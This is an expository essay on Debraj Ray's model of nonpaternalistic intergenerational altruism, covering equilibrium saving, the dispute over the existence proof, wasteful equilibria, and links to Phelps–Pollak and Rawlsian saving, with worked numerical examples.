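# Debraj Ray's model of nonpaternalistic altruism between generations

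## Caring about descendants' consumption or about their utility

A parent consumes part of an endowment and leaves the rest as a bequest. The bequest, plus its earnings, becomes the child's endowment, and the child faces the same choice. Economists use this model for family inheritance and, with a whole generation in the parent's place, for national saving. In both uses, the size of the bequest depends on what the parent cares about. In *Nonpaternalistic intergenerational altruism*, Debraj Ray (1987) assumed that each generation gets utility from its own consumption and from its successors' utilities, and asked what such generations would save if each decided for itself. He defined an equilibrium between generations and gave a theorem that one exists, which later economists have disputed. He also described wasteful equilibria, in which every generation could have consumed more, and found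 that such waste can arise only when people care directly about descendants beyond their own children.

"Utility" has two meanings here. Consumption utility, u(c), is what a generation gets from its own consumption c alone. Total utility, U, is the generation's whole well-being, or consumption utility plus what it gets from caring about descendants. A mother who goes without so that her daughter can study lowers her consumption utility but may raise her total utility.

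Suppose now that generation t cares directly about generation t+1 and about nobody later. It can do so in two ways.

| | Paternalistic altruism | Nonpaternalistic (or pure) altruism |
|---|---|---|
| The parent's total utility | U_t = u(c_t) + b·u(c_{t+1}) | U_t = u(c_t) + a·U_{t+1} |
| What the parent values in the child's life | The child's consumption, by the parent's own standard | The child's total utility |
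| Weights on the consumption utility of parent, child, grandchild, great-grandchild | 1, b, 0, 0 | 1, a, a², a³ |

The positive numbers a and b measure how much the parent cares. Since the same u applies to both generations, the paternalistic parent in the table shares the child's tastes, but she ignores the child's love for the grandchild. If the child passes her bequest on untouched, she gets no utility from it, however much it pleases the child.

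### Unrolling the recursion

The powers of a in the last row come from substitution. The child's total utility obeys the same formula as the parent's, U_{t+1} = u(c_{t+1}) + a·U_{t+2}, and putting this into the parent's formula gives

U_t = u(c_t) + a·u(c_{t+1}) + a²·U_{t+2}.

Replacing U_{t+2} in the same way adds a²·u(c_{t+2}) and leaves a³·U_{t+3} at the end, and so on for each later generation. A parent who cares about nobody but her child therefore puts some weight on the consumption of every later generation.

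The weight a that a parent puts on her child's utility must be less than 1. Suppose each generation gets a utility of 1 from its own consumption. If a = ½, the parent's total utility is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, half from her own consumption and half from caring about her child. In general, total utility is 1/(1 − a), and a is the share of it that comes from caring. If a = 1, the sum is infinite and the equation U = 1 + U has no solution. If a = 2, the equation U = 1 + 2U has the solution U = −1, which implies that every generation would be miserable even though all of them enjoy their consumption.

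Even when a is below 1, the equations don't determine total utility uniquely, because each substitution leaves a term in U for a later generation. If a = ½ again, we can add 1 to the first generation's total utility, 2 to the second's, 4 to the third's and so on, and every equation still holds. Nobody consumes more, and each generation is happier only because its child is. Modellers rule out such solutions by not letting total utility grow without limit.

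In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, Bergstrom (1999) studied the general problem of when people whose utilities depend on one another's have definite preferences over who consumes what. He used the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices, which he extended to an infinite line of people. In its simplest form, dominance requires that the weight of 1 on a person's own total utility exceed the sum of the weights the person puts on everyone else's. For a parent who cares about one child, a must again be below 1, and for one who cares directly about several descendants, the weights on them must sum to less than 1.

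### The case for each

The strongest argument for the nonpaternalistic formula is that it leaves descendants to judge their own lives. Galperti and Strulovici (2017), in *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism*, note that such altruism involves no value judgement about what a descendant's well-being consists of. If a daughter would rather spend her inheritance on her own children than on herself, her mother counts that as a gain because the daughter does.

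Economists had also used the formula well before Ray studied its foundations. Barro (1974), in *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?*, asked whether government debt makes households richer, given that somebody must later pay taxes to service it. He showed that it makes no difference whether those taxes fall due before or after the present holders of the debt die, so long as a chain of operative transfers, meaning gifts or bequests that people actually make, connects present generations to future ones. A mother who receives a tax cut and knows that her son will bear the tax can add the money to her bequest, and she has reason to if his total utility is part of hers. If the tax falls on her grandson instead, she still has reason to, because her son's utility depends on the grandson's. Glenn Loury used the same kind of altruism in 1981 to study transfers within families and the distribution of earnings.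 *On the Existence and Characterization of Markovian Equilibrium* cites both among the users of what it calls simple nonpaternalistic altruism, in which only the next generation's utility counts directly.

However, nonpaternalistic altruism defers to descendants' judgement less than it seems to. Millner (2016), in *Heterogeneous intergenerational altruism*, points out that existing models give everybody the same altruistic preferences, so that people in effect impose their own on their descendants. Suppose a mother has a = ½, but her son gives his own child's utility a weight of only ⅕. If she values his total utility as he would calculate it, her grandchild's consumption gets a weight of ½ × ⅕, or 0.1. The standard formula gives it ½ × ½, or 0.25, because it assumes that the son has the same a as his mother. Galperti and Strulovici defend this practice on two grounds. First, nobody knows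 the preferences of people who will be born many years from now, and one's own may be the best guess. This is a good argument for distant descendants but a poor one for a grown-up son. Second, a generation may think that its preferences are the right ones and that later generations will come to adopt them, a view that is hard to distinguish from paternalism.

On the paternalistic side the first argument is simply that many parents are like that. They want their children to have schooling or a sound house, and they want it whether or not the children agree. In the model of child-rearing by Doepke and Zilibotti (2017), parents have both motives at once, a concern for the child's well-being and a paternalistic one that reflects how far they disagree with the child's natural preferences. (This is a stronger paternalism than the table's, since it does concern tastes.)

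The other argument for paternalistic altruism is its simplicity. A parent needs to forecast only what her child will consume, and needs to know nothing about the child's preferences. Because no one's utility depends on anyone else's utility, there is no infinite sum that must converge and no restriction on b. A parent with b = 3 is unusually devoted, but her preferences are coherent. The drawback of the simple version is that it gives zero weight to every generation after the child, so the parent ignores her grandchildren's ruin. Paternalistic models need not have this drawback. In the one that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak published in 1968, each generation values the consumption of all later ones.

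### Altruism as a pattern of choice

Both formulas express altruism as a number that multiplies somebody's utility. Dziewulski and Woźny (February 2026) start from choices instead in *On pure altruism*. They describe a parent by a rule that takes any preferences the child might have and gives the preferences by which the parent will choose for them both. Whenever the child is indifferent, the parent follows her own core preferences. One parent is more altruistic than another if the child, whatever the child wants, prefers the first parent's choices. A parent is an altruist if she is more altruistic than somebody who has the same core preferences and always follows them.

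From this they prove that a person is an altruist if and only if she obeys the Pareto principle with respect to her core preferences and the child's preferences. Where the two agree, she does what both favour. For example, a father is not an altruist in this sense if his core preferences and his daughter's preferences both favour piano over football, but he sends her to football.

A paternalist in this scheme is a parent whose rule is constant, meaning that the parent's preferences don't depend on the child's. Paternalists can still be very generous. A parent with a large b gives a great deal, but would give the same to a child with different preferences. Dziewulski and Woźny show that if children's possible preferences are varied enough, no paternalist is more altruistic than a different paternalist, because some possible children would prefer one parent and some the other.

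They also object to the utility formulas, and the objection applies directly to the recursion. Suppose a child prefers option 0 to option 1, and a parent whose own utility is one unit higher from option 1 adds the child's utility to her own. If the child's utility is 0 from option 0 and −½ from option 1, the parent picks option 1. If the child's utility from option 1 is −2 instead, she picks option 0. Yet both pairs of numbers represent the same ranking by the child. Similarly, a·U_{t+1} has no definite meaning without fixed units for U_{t+1}. The standard model fixes them by giving every generation the same u and the same a, an assumption that Millner questions. The objection seems right, but the choice-based approach cannot yet replace the recursion in a theory of saving, because it has only one parent and one child, and the child makes no decision that affects the parent.

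### Why saving is a game

In a line of generations, the child decides how to use the bequest, and the parent cannot bind that choice. Once a son inherits, he may consume everything, and no contract obliges him to provide for a daughter not yet born. His mother therefore has to predict what he will do with the bequest when she chooses how much to leave him.

How much this matters depends on the kind of altruism. Consider a grandmother, her son and his daughter, who will have no children. Suppose goods can be stored but don't grow, and utility from consumption is logarithmic, so a person dividing goods between two people does so in proportion to the weights he or she puts on their consumption. The son has received 30 units. He puts a weight of 1 on his own consumption and ½ on his daughter's, so he consumes 20 and leaves her 10.

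A paternalistic grandmother with b = ½ would have her son consume all 30, because she doesn't care about her granddaughter's consumption. A grandmother who follows the nonpaternalistic recursion with a = ½ gives her son's consumption a weight of ½ and her granddaughter's ¼. These weights are in the same proportion as his, so she is content with what he does. Now suppose she cares directly about both, with a weight of ½ on her son's total utility and ¼ on her granddaughter's. Her granddaughter's consumption then counts once through the son's utility and once directly, for a weight of ¼ + ¼, equal to the weight on his. This grandmother would have him leave 15. Galperti and Strulovici make the same point with a family of the same structure, and add that she would agree with her son about keeping more if she were in his position. Ray allowed for this kind of direct concern for any number of future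 generations.

If there is a last generation, one can solve such a game backwards, starting with that generation's choice and working back to the first. An endless line has no last generation to start from, so economists look instead for a savings policy that each generation finds best if all later ones follow it. A savings policy specifies how much a generation saves from each possible endowment. A policy that meets this condition is called a stationary Markov perfect equilibrium. It is "stationary" because every generation has the same policy, "Markov" because saving depends only on the current endowment and not on how the family came by it, and "perfect" because the policy is best from every endowment, including those the family would reach only through somebody's mistake. Ray took the idea from subgame perfect equilibrium, the standard notion in game theory for players who move one after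 another.

Suppose the same family goes on for ever, with the nonpaternalistic recursion, a = ½ and the policy "save half". The grandmother has 80. If she leaves 40, her son will consume 20 and leave 20, and his daughter will consume 10 and leave 10. When every descendant saves a fixed share, doubling the bequest doubles the consumption of each of them. Their weights in her total utility are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 1, the weight on her own consumption. Her best choice is therefore to divide her endowment evenly and leave 40, and her son also saves half for the same reason. If all her descendants saved a third instead, the weights would still add up to 1 and she would still save half, so "save a third" would not be her best policy even when they all followed it.

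In the paternalistic family with b = ½, each generation saves a third in equilibrium. The grandmother values only her own consumption, with a weight of 1, and her son's, with a weight of ½, so she consumes 60 of her 90 and leaves 30. He consumes 20 and leaves 10, as she knew he would, though she would have preferred him to leave nothing.

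## Ray's 1987 results: equilibrium, existence and inefficiency

The families described so far had simple utility functions, goods that don't grow in storage and direct concern for one or two descendants. The model in *Nonpaternalistic intergenerational altruism* is much more general. A generation starts with an endowment y, saves x and consumes y − x. A production function f turns its saving into the next generation's endowment, f(x). The generation's total utility is

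U_t = W(c_t, U_{t+1}, U_{t+2}, …),

where W increases with the generation's own consumption and with the total utility of every descendant it cares about directly. There can be any number of these. If there is only one, U_t = u(c_t) + a·U_{t+1} is an example of the formula.

An equilibrium consists of a savings policy, s, and an indirect utility function, v, where v(y) is the total utility that a generation reaches from endowment y by saving as well as it can. A parent who saves x gives her child f(x). The child then saves s(f(x)), so the grandchild starts with f(s(f(x))), and so on down the line. The pair is an equilibrium if for every y

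v(y) = max over x of W(y − x, v(f(x)), v(f(s(f(x)))), …), with x between 0 and y,

and if x = s(y) attains this maximum.

The savings policy must therefore be a best reply to itself, like "save half" in the earlier family with a = ½. A nonpaternalistic parent has to forecast both what her descendants will do and how well off they will be, and the function v is her forecast of how well off they will be. When she uses v to choose her best x, the total utility she reaches must also equal v(y).

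### A worked equilibrium

Let f(x) = 4√x and U_t = ln c_t + ½U_{t+1} + ¼U_{t+2}, so that each generation cares directly about its child and grandchild. In one equilibrium, every generation saves 5/16 of its endowment, and v(y) = A + (16/11)·ln y, where A is a constant.

To check this, suppose a parent saves x. Her child's endowment is then proportional to the square root of x, and her grandchild's to the fourth root. By the formula for v, the child's total utility is a constant plus (8/11)·ln x, and the grandchild's is a constant plus (4/11)·ln x. The parent weights these by ½ and ¼, so the coefficient on ln x is 4/11 + 1/11 = 5/11. She therefore maximises ln(y − x) + (5/11)·ln x. To do so, she consumes and saves in the ratio 11 to 5, which means saving 5/16 of her endowment, as her descendants do. Since 1 + 5/11 = 16/11, her own total utility is a constant plus (16/11)·ln y, which matches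 the formula for v.

A savings policy can be a best reply to itself even when the forecast of total utility is wrong. Suppose everyone saves 5/16, but the parent believes each descendant is 10 units happier than v implies. Her choice doesn't change, because she expects the extra 10 units whatever she saves. But she would calculate her own total utility as only 7.5 units above v, since the weights ½ and ¼ add up to ¾. Her belief about her descendants would then not hold for her, although she is in the same position as they are.

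### One successor or several

If a generation cares directly only about its child, the equilibrium condition shrinks to

v(y) = max over x of W(y − x, v(f(x))).

The savings policy no longer appears on the right-hand side, so this is an ordinary dynamic programming problem. One starts with any bounded guess at v, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess and repeats. If the parent puts a weight a on her child's utility, each round multiplies the error by at most a. With a = ½, an error of at most 8 falls to at most 4 after one round and at most 2 after two. The guesses converge on v, and s(y) is then the x that attains the maximum.

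With two successors the condition becomes

v(y) = max over x of W(y − x, v(f(x)), v(f(s(f(x))))),

and s is back. The parent cannot tell how well off her grandchild will be until she knows how much her child will save. Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2023), in *Dynastic preferences, recursive utility and time consistency*, remark that this may seem surprising, since nobody in the model cares directly about what descendants choose to consume. Their choices matter because they determine the endowments, and so the utilities, of people further down the line. One can no longer find v first and read s off from it, because each depends on the other. This is also why it is so much harder to prove that an equilibrium exists.

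### Why capital converges

Ray found that in equilibrium the capital stock either never falls or never rises from one generation to the next, and therefore converges to a steady state. The argument is short if richer generations save at least as much as poorer ones.

Richer generations save more when utility from own consumption is separate from the rest of utility and has diminishing returns. Raising saving from 3 to 4 has the same effect on descendants whichever generation does it, but a richer generation loses less utility by giving up that unit because it consumes more. If the poorer generation finds the extra unit worth saving, so does the richer one. Balbus and colleagues use a more general version of this condition to show that saving rises with the endowment in every equilibrium of their model. A slightly richer generation may still save so much more that it consumes less.

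Suppose the child starts with more than the parent did. He saves at least as much as she did, so the grandchild starts with at least as much as he did. The same reasoning applies to each later generation, so endowments never fall. Similarly, if the child starts with less than the parent did, endowments never rise. The family therefore cannot go through cycles of wealth and poverty. Diminishing returns also keep endowments within bounds. With f(x) = 4√x, a family that starts with 16 or less can never have more than 16, even if it saves everything. Since endowments move in only one direction and stay within bounds, they must converge. Their limit is a steady state, provided that the savings policy doesn't jump at that point.

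In the worked equilibrium, a generation with endowment y leaves the next one √(5y). A family that starts with 20 has 10 in the next generation, then about 7.1, 5.9 and 5.5, and its endowment approaches 5. A family that starts with 1.25 has 2.5, then about 3.5 and 4.2, and its endowment also approaches 5.

### The dispute over existence

The worked example has an equilibrium because its functions are convenient, but whether Ray's general model has one is disputed. The reviewer for zbMATH, a database of mathematical reviews, credited *Nonpaternalistic intergenerational altruism* with an existence proof for an "extremely general" form of altruism, in which a generation's utility may depend on the utilities of any number of later generations. Morand and Reffett, in *On the Existence and Characterization of Markovian Equilibrium*, also credit Ray with demonstrating existence. However, they study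 altruism towards a single successor, where dynamic programming already gives an equilibrium under standard conditions, so their remark is weak evidence about the harder, general case.

In *Non-paternalistic intergenerational altruism revisited* (2016), Łukasz Balbus, Anna Jaśkiewicz and Andrzej Nowak proved that an equilibrium exists in a version of the model where production is random and non-atomic, meaning that no single endowment has a positive probability. In 2020 they still described the existence of an equilibrium in Ray's own model, where production is deterministic, as an open problem.

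Ray's descriptions of his work don't settle the matter. On his website, Ray's two-sentence summary of the 1987 paper covers the equilibrium concept and the possibility of inefficiency but doesn't mention an existence theorem. In his summary there of a 1989 paper with Douglas Bernheim, he writes that earlier work on deterministic models had established existence "only under extremely restrictive conditions". If that includes the 1987 theorem, it is hard to reconcile with the reviewer's description, but Ray may have meant only paternalistic models.

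Randomness helps because the amount a generation saves can jump as its endowment rises. Suppose a son saves 2 units from any endowment below 10 and 5 units from any endowment above it, and is indifferent between saving 2 and saving 5 at exactly 10. His mother wants him to provide for his daughter, and would like to leave him the smallest endowment from which he will save 5. Whether she has a best choice depends on what he does at exactly 10. If he saves 5 there, she leaves him 10, but if he saves 2, she has no best choice, because for any endowment above 10 she would prefer a smaller one that is still above 10.

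Now suppose chance raises or lowers the amount she intends him to have by up to 1 unit, with all changes in that range equally likely. The probability that he saves 5 then rises smoothly from 0 when she aims for 9 to 1 when she aims for 11. His choice at exactly 10 no longer matters, because the probability that he has exactly 10 is zero.

Balbus and colleagues give a reason of this kind for excluding deterministic production from their 2023 theorems. Their method treats two savings policies as the same if they differ only where they jump. They note that without non-atomic randomness, the best reply may not be well defined, and they cite an example from the 2016 paper. This explains why their method needs randomness, but it doesn't identify a mistake in Ray's proof, and a different method might work without randomness. Neither side seems to have settled the question since. Balbus's list of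 publications, which runs to 2026, includes no title that indicates a proof or a counterexample for the deterministic case.

Economists have a deterministic existence theorem for one kind of paternalistic altruism, the standard bequest game, in which each generation cares about its own consumption and its child's. The savings policy matters even with a single successor, because the child consumes f(x) − s(f(x)). Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2014) report that Wolfgang Leininger, and Bernheim and Ray, independently proved that this game has a Markov perfect equilibrium. Bernheim and Ray issued their proof as a technical report in 1983, and Leininger published his in 1986. To go beyond such special cases, Bernheim and Ray added uncertainty in production in a 1989 paper, which gave them an existence theorem for "very general forms of altruism".

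### What holds when production is random

The 2023 theorems establish that a Markov perfect equilibrium exists in a wide class of economies. A generation may care about the total utilities of all its descendants, and preferences and technology may differ between generations. Balbus and colleagues assume that endowments stay within a fixed bound, that a larger investment makes larger endowments more likely, and that the condition that makes saving rise with the endowment holds. Each generation may have a different savings policy in this equilibrium, but if preferences and technology are the same for every generation, there is also an equilibrium of the kind Ray defined, in which all generations follow the same policy.

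The proof also gives a way to find every equilibrium of this kind. For each generation, it starts with all pairs of a savings policy and an indirect utility function that rise with the endowment. It then discards any pair that is not a best reply to any combination of later generations' pairs. This leaves fewer combinations to reply to, so more pairs fail in the next round. The pairs that survive every round are exactly the equilibria.

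The theorems also allow altruism to depend on wealth. In one example, each generation cares about its children and grandchildren, and gives its grandchildren more weight the richer it is. A parent who invests heavily makes her children richer, and so makes them care more about their own grandchildren, who are her great-grandchildren. She doesn't care directly about her great-grandchildren, so her investment increases the disagreement between her and her children over how much to pass on.

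The theorems require that the way generations judge risk satisfy a continuity condition. Averaging utility over the possible outcomes satisfies it, but judging a prospect by its median outcome doesn't, because a very small change in the odds or in a descendant's prospects can make the median jump. This brings back the kind of jump that randomness removed.

### Wasteful equilibria

Even where an equilibrium exists, it may leave every generation worse off than it could be. Ray described a class of cases in which the economy could provide more consumption at every date than it does in equilibrium. This is an extreme form of consumption inefficiency, since an outcome counts as inefficient if even one generation could consume more without any other consuming less.

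The production function f(x) = 4√x can illustrate this kind of failure, although the example is not Ray's. The table shows what happens if every generation saves the same amount.

| Saving | Endowment | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 12 | 3 |
| 16 | 16 | 0 |

Suppose every generation has saved 9. The present one has 12, and if it saves 9 again, it consumes 3, and so does everyone after it. If it saves only 4, it consumes 8. The next generation then starts with 8, and if it also saves 4, it consumes 4, as can every later generation. Everybody gains, because the family had accumulated so much capital that the last unit saved added only about two-thirds of a unit to the next endowment.

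Saving 1 forever also gives a consumption of 3, but without waste. To move from there to saving 4, a generation with an endowment of 4 would have to consume nothing. A family that saves 1 may save too little by some ethical standards, but it cannot give anyone more without giving someone else less.

If each generation's altruism extends directly only to its child, waste of this kind cannot occur. Dynamic programming then gives the feasible path that the first generation likes best. This path is efficient because the first generation's total utility rises with consumption at every date, so it would prefer any feasible path that gave some generation more consumption and none less.

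This reasoning fails when generations care directly about later descendants, because the first generation can choose only its own saving. In the illustration, it gains from cutting its saving to 4 if its descendants then save 4 as well. If saving 9 is still its best choice in an equilibrium, it must expect them to respond to the smaller endowment in some other way, one bad enough to outweigh its own extra consumption. Each generation could be in this position, so the waste could go on forever.

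Caring about grandchildren doesn't by itself lead to waste, however. In the worked equilibrium, each generation cares directly about its grandchild, but in the steady state it saves only about 1.6 of its endowment of 5 and consumes about 3.4. Saving is well below 4, the level that maximizes sustainable consumption. For any weights a and b on the child's and grandchild's utilities, the equilibrium share saved is a/2 + b/4. Because a and b must add up to less than 1, this is always below one half, the share saved when every generation saves 4 out of 8.

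### Efficiency under paternalistic altruism

*Economic Growth with Intergenerational Altruism* (Bernheim and Ray, 1987), published the same year as Ray's paper, reached a nearly opposite result for generations that care about their descendants' consumption. Under certain natural conditions, equilibria are efficient in consumption but never Pareto optimal in the traditional sense. No reallocation could give one generation more to consume without giving another less, but some reallocation could make one generation happier without making another less happy.

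The paternalistic family with b = ½ shows how both can be true. The grandmother consumes 60 of her 90 units, her son consumes 20 and he leaves 10. The family wastes nothing, so no one can consume more unless someone else consumes less. But if the grandmother consumed 59 and her son 21, with 10 still going to his daughter, both the grandmother and her son would be better off. He would consume more, and she would value his extra unit more than her own sixtieth, because she gives his consumption half weight but he has only a third as much as she does. The daughter and everyone after her would be unaffected. Yet the grandmother won't leave the extra unit, because in equilibrium her son would save a third of it, and she doesn't care about his daughter. She would accept the exchange only if he could promise to consume the whole unit.

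*The non-dismal science of intergenerational affective interactions*, a later paper in Games and Economic Behavior, shows that disagreement between generations is not enough to cause inefficiency. The outcomes of backward induction are efficient if generations care about one another's well-being rather than one another's choices, and if none alters what later ones can choose from. This result doesn't conflict with Ray's, because in a saving model every bequest alters what the next generation can choose from.

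Ray later proved a related theorem with Rajiv Vohra in *Games of Love and Hate* (2020). It covers games in which each player's utility depends only on the player's own action and the other players' utilities, whether the player likes or hates the others. Every equilibrium of such a game is Pareto optimal if each combination of actions determines everyone's utility uniquely and some further technical conditions hold. A line of savers doesn't fit this description either, because a mother's saving limits what her son can consume, so his utility depends on her action as well as on her utility.

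## Comparison with Phelps–Pollak and Rawlsian saving

Nearly twenty years before Ray's paper, economists already had a model of generations that disagree about saving, and it contained no concern for anyone's total utility. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, assumed that each generation values the consumption of all later ones:

U_t = u(c_t) + β·[δ·u(c_{t+1}) + δ²·u(c_{t+2}) + δ³·u(c_{t+3}) + …].

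The weights 1, βδ, βδ² and so on are called quasi-hyperbolic. With β below 1, they drop sharply after the present generation and then decline at a steady rate. Phelps and Pollak called the case β = 1 "perfect altruism", because a generation then weighs its own consumption against its child's in the same way that it weighs the consumption of any two successive later generations. As Jaśkiewicz and Nowak describe the model, each generation lives for one period, and its savings earn a constant return.

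For a large class of these preferences, people would save no differently from people who care about their descendants' total utilities. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002) studied the same question in *Discounting and Future Selves* for one person and that person's future selves, where the mathematics is identical.

### From utilities to consumption weights

Suppose each generation cares directly about all its descendants and puts a weight of γα^k on the total utility of the generation k steps ahead:

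U_t = u(c_t) + γ·[α·U_{t+1} + α²·U_{t+2} + α³·U_{t+3} + …].

Let S_t stand for the sum in brackets. The child's own sum, S_{t+1}, begins one generation later, so S_t = α·(U_{t+1} + S_{t+1}). The child's total utility is U_{t+1} = u(c_{t+1}) + γ·S_{t+1}, and substituting this gives

S_t = α·u(c_{t+1}) + α(1 + γ)·S_{t+1}.

Repeating the substitution multiplies the weight by δ = α(1 + γ) for each further generation. The weight on consumption utility k generations ahead is then γα·δ^{k−1}, which equals the Phelps–Pollak weight βδ^k with β = γ/(1 + γ). The sum of these weights converges only if δ < 1, which is equivalent to Bergstrom's condition that the weights on descendants' total utilities add up to less than 1.

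For example, let α = 0.6 and γ = 0.5. The weights on the total utilities of child, grandchild and great-grandchild are 0.3, 0.18 and 0.108, and the whole series sums to 0.75. The formulas give δ = 0.9 and β = ⅓, so the weights on consumption, starting with the present generation's, are 1, 0.3, 0.27 and 0.243. The grandchild's 0.27 consists of 0.18 from direct concern and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 through the child.

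The conversion also works in reverse, with any β and δ between 0 and 1 corresponding to γ = β/(1 − β) and α = δ(1 − β). A Phelps–Pollak family with β = ⅓ and δ = 0.9 therefore ranks all consumption paths exactly as the family with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.5 does. We could not tell from any record of their saving which family values its descendants' utilities and which values their consumption.

Stephen Fels and Richard Zeckhauser had derived the link in a Harvard discussion paper in 1968, the year Phelps and Pollak published their model. In the published version, *Perfect and total altruism across the generations* (2008), they concluded that perfect altruism is incompatible with caring about total utilities, because no finite γ makes β equal to 1. But their formula assumes that each generation cares directly about every later one. If each generation cares directly only about the next, the weights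 are those of the one-successor recursion, 1, a, a² and so on, and β equals 1.

Galperti and Strulovici take this as a reason to reverse the usual labels. On their view, the "perfect" altruist cares about her grandchildren only because her child does, while the "imperfect" one cares about them directly and so is more deeply altruistic. But Phelps and Pollak's label describes something different, namely how evenly a generation treats itself and its successors, and on that measure a low β is still a bias towards the present. With α fixed, more concern for descendants' utilities reduces this bias. In the example, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises β from 0.33 to 0.375 and δ from 0.9 to 0.96.

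### Where the equivalence stops

If each generation puts fixed, non-negative weights on its descendants' total utilities, and these add up to less than 1, some set of non-negative weights on its own and its descendants' consumption will always give the same choices. The consumption weights need not follow the Phelps–Pollak pattern. In the worked equilibrium of Ray's model, each generation puts a weight of ½ on its child's total utility and ¼ on its grandchild's. The corresponding consumption weights begin 1, ½, ½, ⅜, 5/16, so the child's and grandchild's consumption count equally. Sáez-Martí and Weibull show that a parent who puts weights of 0.6 on the child's total utility and 0.36 on the grandchild's gives the grandchild's consumption more weight than the child's, 0.72 against 0.6.

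The reverse translation can produce spite, in the form of negative weights on some descendants' utilities. The paternalistic parent with b = ½, for example, cares about her child's consumption and nothing later. Describing her choices in terms of total utilities requires a weight of ½ on her child's, −¼ on her grandchild's, ⅛ on her great-grandchild's, and so on with alternating signs. Her child's total utility includes his pleasure in his own child's consumption, which she doesn't share, so the negative weight on her grandchild's utility subtracts it.

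Sáez-Martí and Weibull prove that no negative weights arise if the discount factor from each generation to the next never falls as one looks further ahead. Phelps–Pollak weights with β below 1 meet this condition, since the factor is βδ for the first step and δ for every later one. The parent with b = ½ does not meet it, because her factor drops from ½ to 0. Choices about saving could therefore rule out nonpaternalistic altruism of this additive kind in a family, but could never confirm it.

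Valuing utilities makes a more visible difference when the value of a descendant's happiness is not proportional to its amount. Galperti and Strulovici's general formula is

U_t = u(c_t) + α·G(U_{t+1}) + α²·G(U_{t+2}) + …,

where G is an increasing function. The weight on the child's consumption is α times the slope of G at the child's total utility. Suppose α = 0.6 and the slope is 0.5 when a son is happy and 0.6 when he is less happy. If he learns that his own grandchildren will be poor, his total utility falls, and the weight his mother puts on his consumption rises from 0.3 to 0.36, although he consumes as much as before. A Phelps–Pollak mother's weight would stay the same. Galperti and Strulovici prove that, given their other axioms, the Phelps–Pollak formula holds only if such effects are absent, so that a mother's trade-off between her own consumption and her son's never depends on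 what his descendants consume.

That condition is convenient, but it seems doubtful as a description of parents. Many would help a son more if he had bad news about his family. But they might also do so out of direct concern for the poorer descendants, since he could pass the help on to them, and an observer would have to separate that motive from concern for the son himself.

### What disagreement costs

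Direct concern for descendants beyond the next generation makes generations disagree, whether or not G is linear. Galperti and Strulovici prove that if all generations have the same nonpaternalistic preferences, their plans are time-consistent only if each generation cares directly about its child alone. Otherwise, a later generation choosing afresh departs from the plan that an earlier one thought best. Galperti and Strulovici conclude that we should normally expect this time inconsistency.

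Suppose the family with weights 1, 0.3, 0.27, 0.243 and so on has logarithmic utility, and each unit saved becomes 4/3 units for the next generation. If all descendants save a fixed share, the present generation splits its endowment between saving and consumption in proportion to the sum of its descendants' weights and the weight on its own consumption, as in the earlier family that saved half. These are 3 and 1, so it saves three-quarters. In general, the equilibrium saving rate is βδ/(1 − δ + βδ), which here is 0.3/0.4 = 75%.

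Suppose the first generation has 100. It consumes 25 and leaves 75, which grows to 100 for its child. The first generation would like the child to consume only 10, because it gives the child's consumption a weight of 0.3 and all later consumption a weight of 2.7. But the child gives its own consumption a weight of 1 and all later consumption a weight of 3, so it consumes 25, as does every generation after it.

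If all generations could commit to one constant saving rate, the rate that gives the first generation the most total utility would be 30/34, or about 88%. The table compares the two policies.

| Generation | Consumption if all save 75% | Consumption if all save 88% | Gain in total utility from the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 25 | 13.8 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 25 | 16.3 | 3.2 |
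| 4 | 25 | 19.2 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 25 | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 25 | 26.5 | 5.1 |

The first five generations consume less under the higher rate, but every generation has more total utility. The first loses about 0.75 in utility from its own consumption and gains about 2.6 from what its descendants consume. Still, the higher rate is not an equilibrium, because each generation wants the others to save more than it is willing to save itself. If all later generations saved 88%, their weights would still add up to 3, and the present generation would do best by saving 75%.

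The equilibrium is therefore Pareto inefficient in total utilities but, like that of the paternalistic family with b = ½, efficient in consumption. Consumption inefficiency, however, always implies Pareto inefficiency in total utilities, because every generation's total utility rises with its own consumption and that of its descendants.

The result doesn't depend on whether the family values consumption or utilities, because the two formulas assign the same total utility to every path. It fits the finding in the title of Pearce (2008), *Nonpaternalistic sympathy and the inefficiency of consistent intertemporal plans*, where a consistent plan is one that later generations will be willing to carry out. But the loss requires direct concern for descendants beyond the child, because under the one-successor recursion the equilibrium is already the path that the first generation likes best.

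### Rawls and the worst-off generation

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what saving rule people would accept if they didn't know which generation they belonged to. Within a society, he favoured arrangements that make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Economists call this "maximin", short for maximizing the minimum.

Maximin rules out saving when applied directly to generations. Simmons (1975), in *Intertemporal Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, explains that if each generation cares only about its own consumption, saving always benefits later generations at the expense of the first, for which nobody saved. A society that starts poor must then stay poor. Rawls rejected this conclusion, and his just savings principle requires each generation to save until just institutions are secure, after which net saving may stop. He assumed that people in the original position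 (the imagined meeting at which they choose principles) would accept this burden because they care about their descendants. HET Website's account of the economic literature, *Intertemporal Justice*, quotes his suggestion that they represent family lines, with ties of sentiment between generations.

Kenneth Arrow in 1973 and Partha Dasgupta in 1974 turned this suggestion into a model. They used the paternalistic formula, in which a generation's total utility is u(c_t) + b·u(c_{t+1}), and looked for the path that maximizes the lowest total utility of any generation. Suga and Udagawa (2007), in *Axiomatic Re-examination of the Maximin Principle in Arrow-Dasgupta Economy*, give Arrow's solution for the case in which the return on saving more than offsets the discount on the child's consumption. The solution groups generations into successive pairs of parent and child. Each pair gets the resources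 that two generations would use at the constant level of consumption that keeps capital intact, divided as the parent likes best. The same two consumption levels repeat forever.

Let utility be logarithmic, b = 0.8, the initial capital 1 and the return factor 2, so that each unit saved becomes two. Consuming 0.5 in each generation would keep capital at 1. Over two generations, this uses 0.5 + 0.5/2 = 0.75 units of the initial capital, because each unit the child consumes requires saving only half a unit. The parent prefers to divide the 0.75 between herself and her child in the ratio 1 to 0.8, so she consumes about 0.417 and her child consumes about 0.667. The child inherits about 1.167 and leaves 1 to the grandchild, who again consumes about 0.417.

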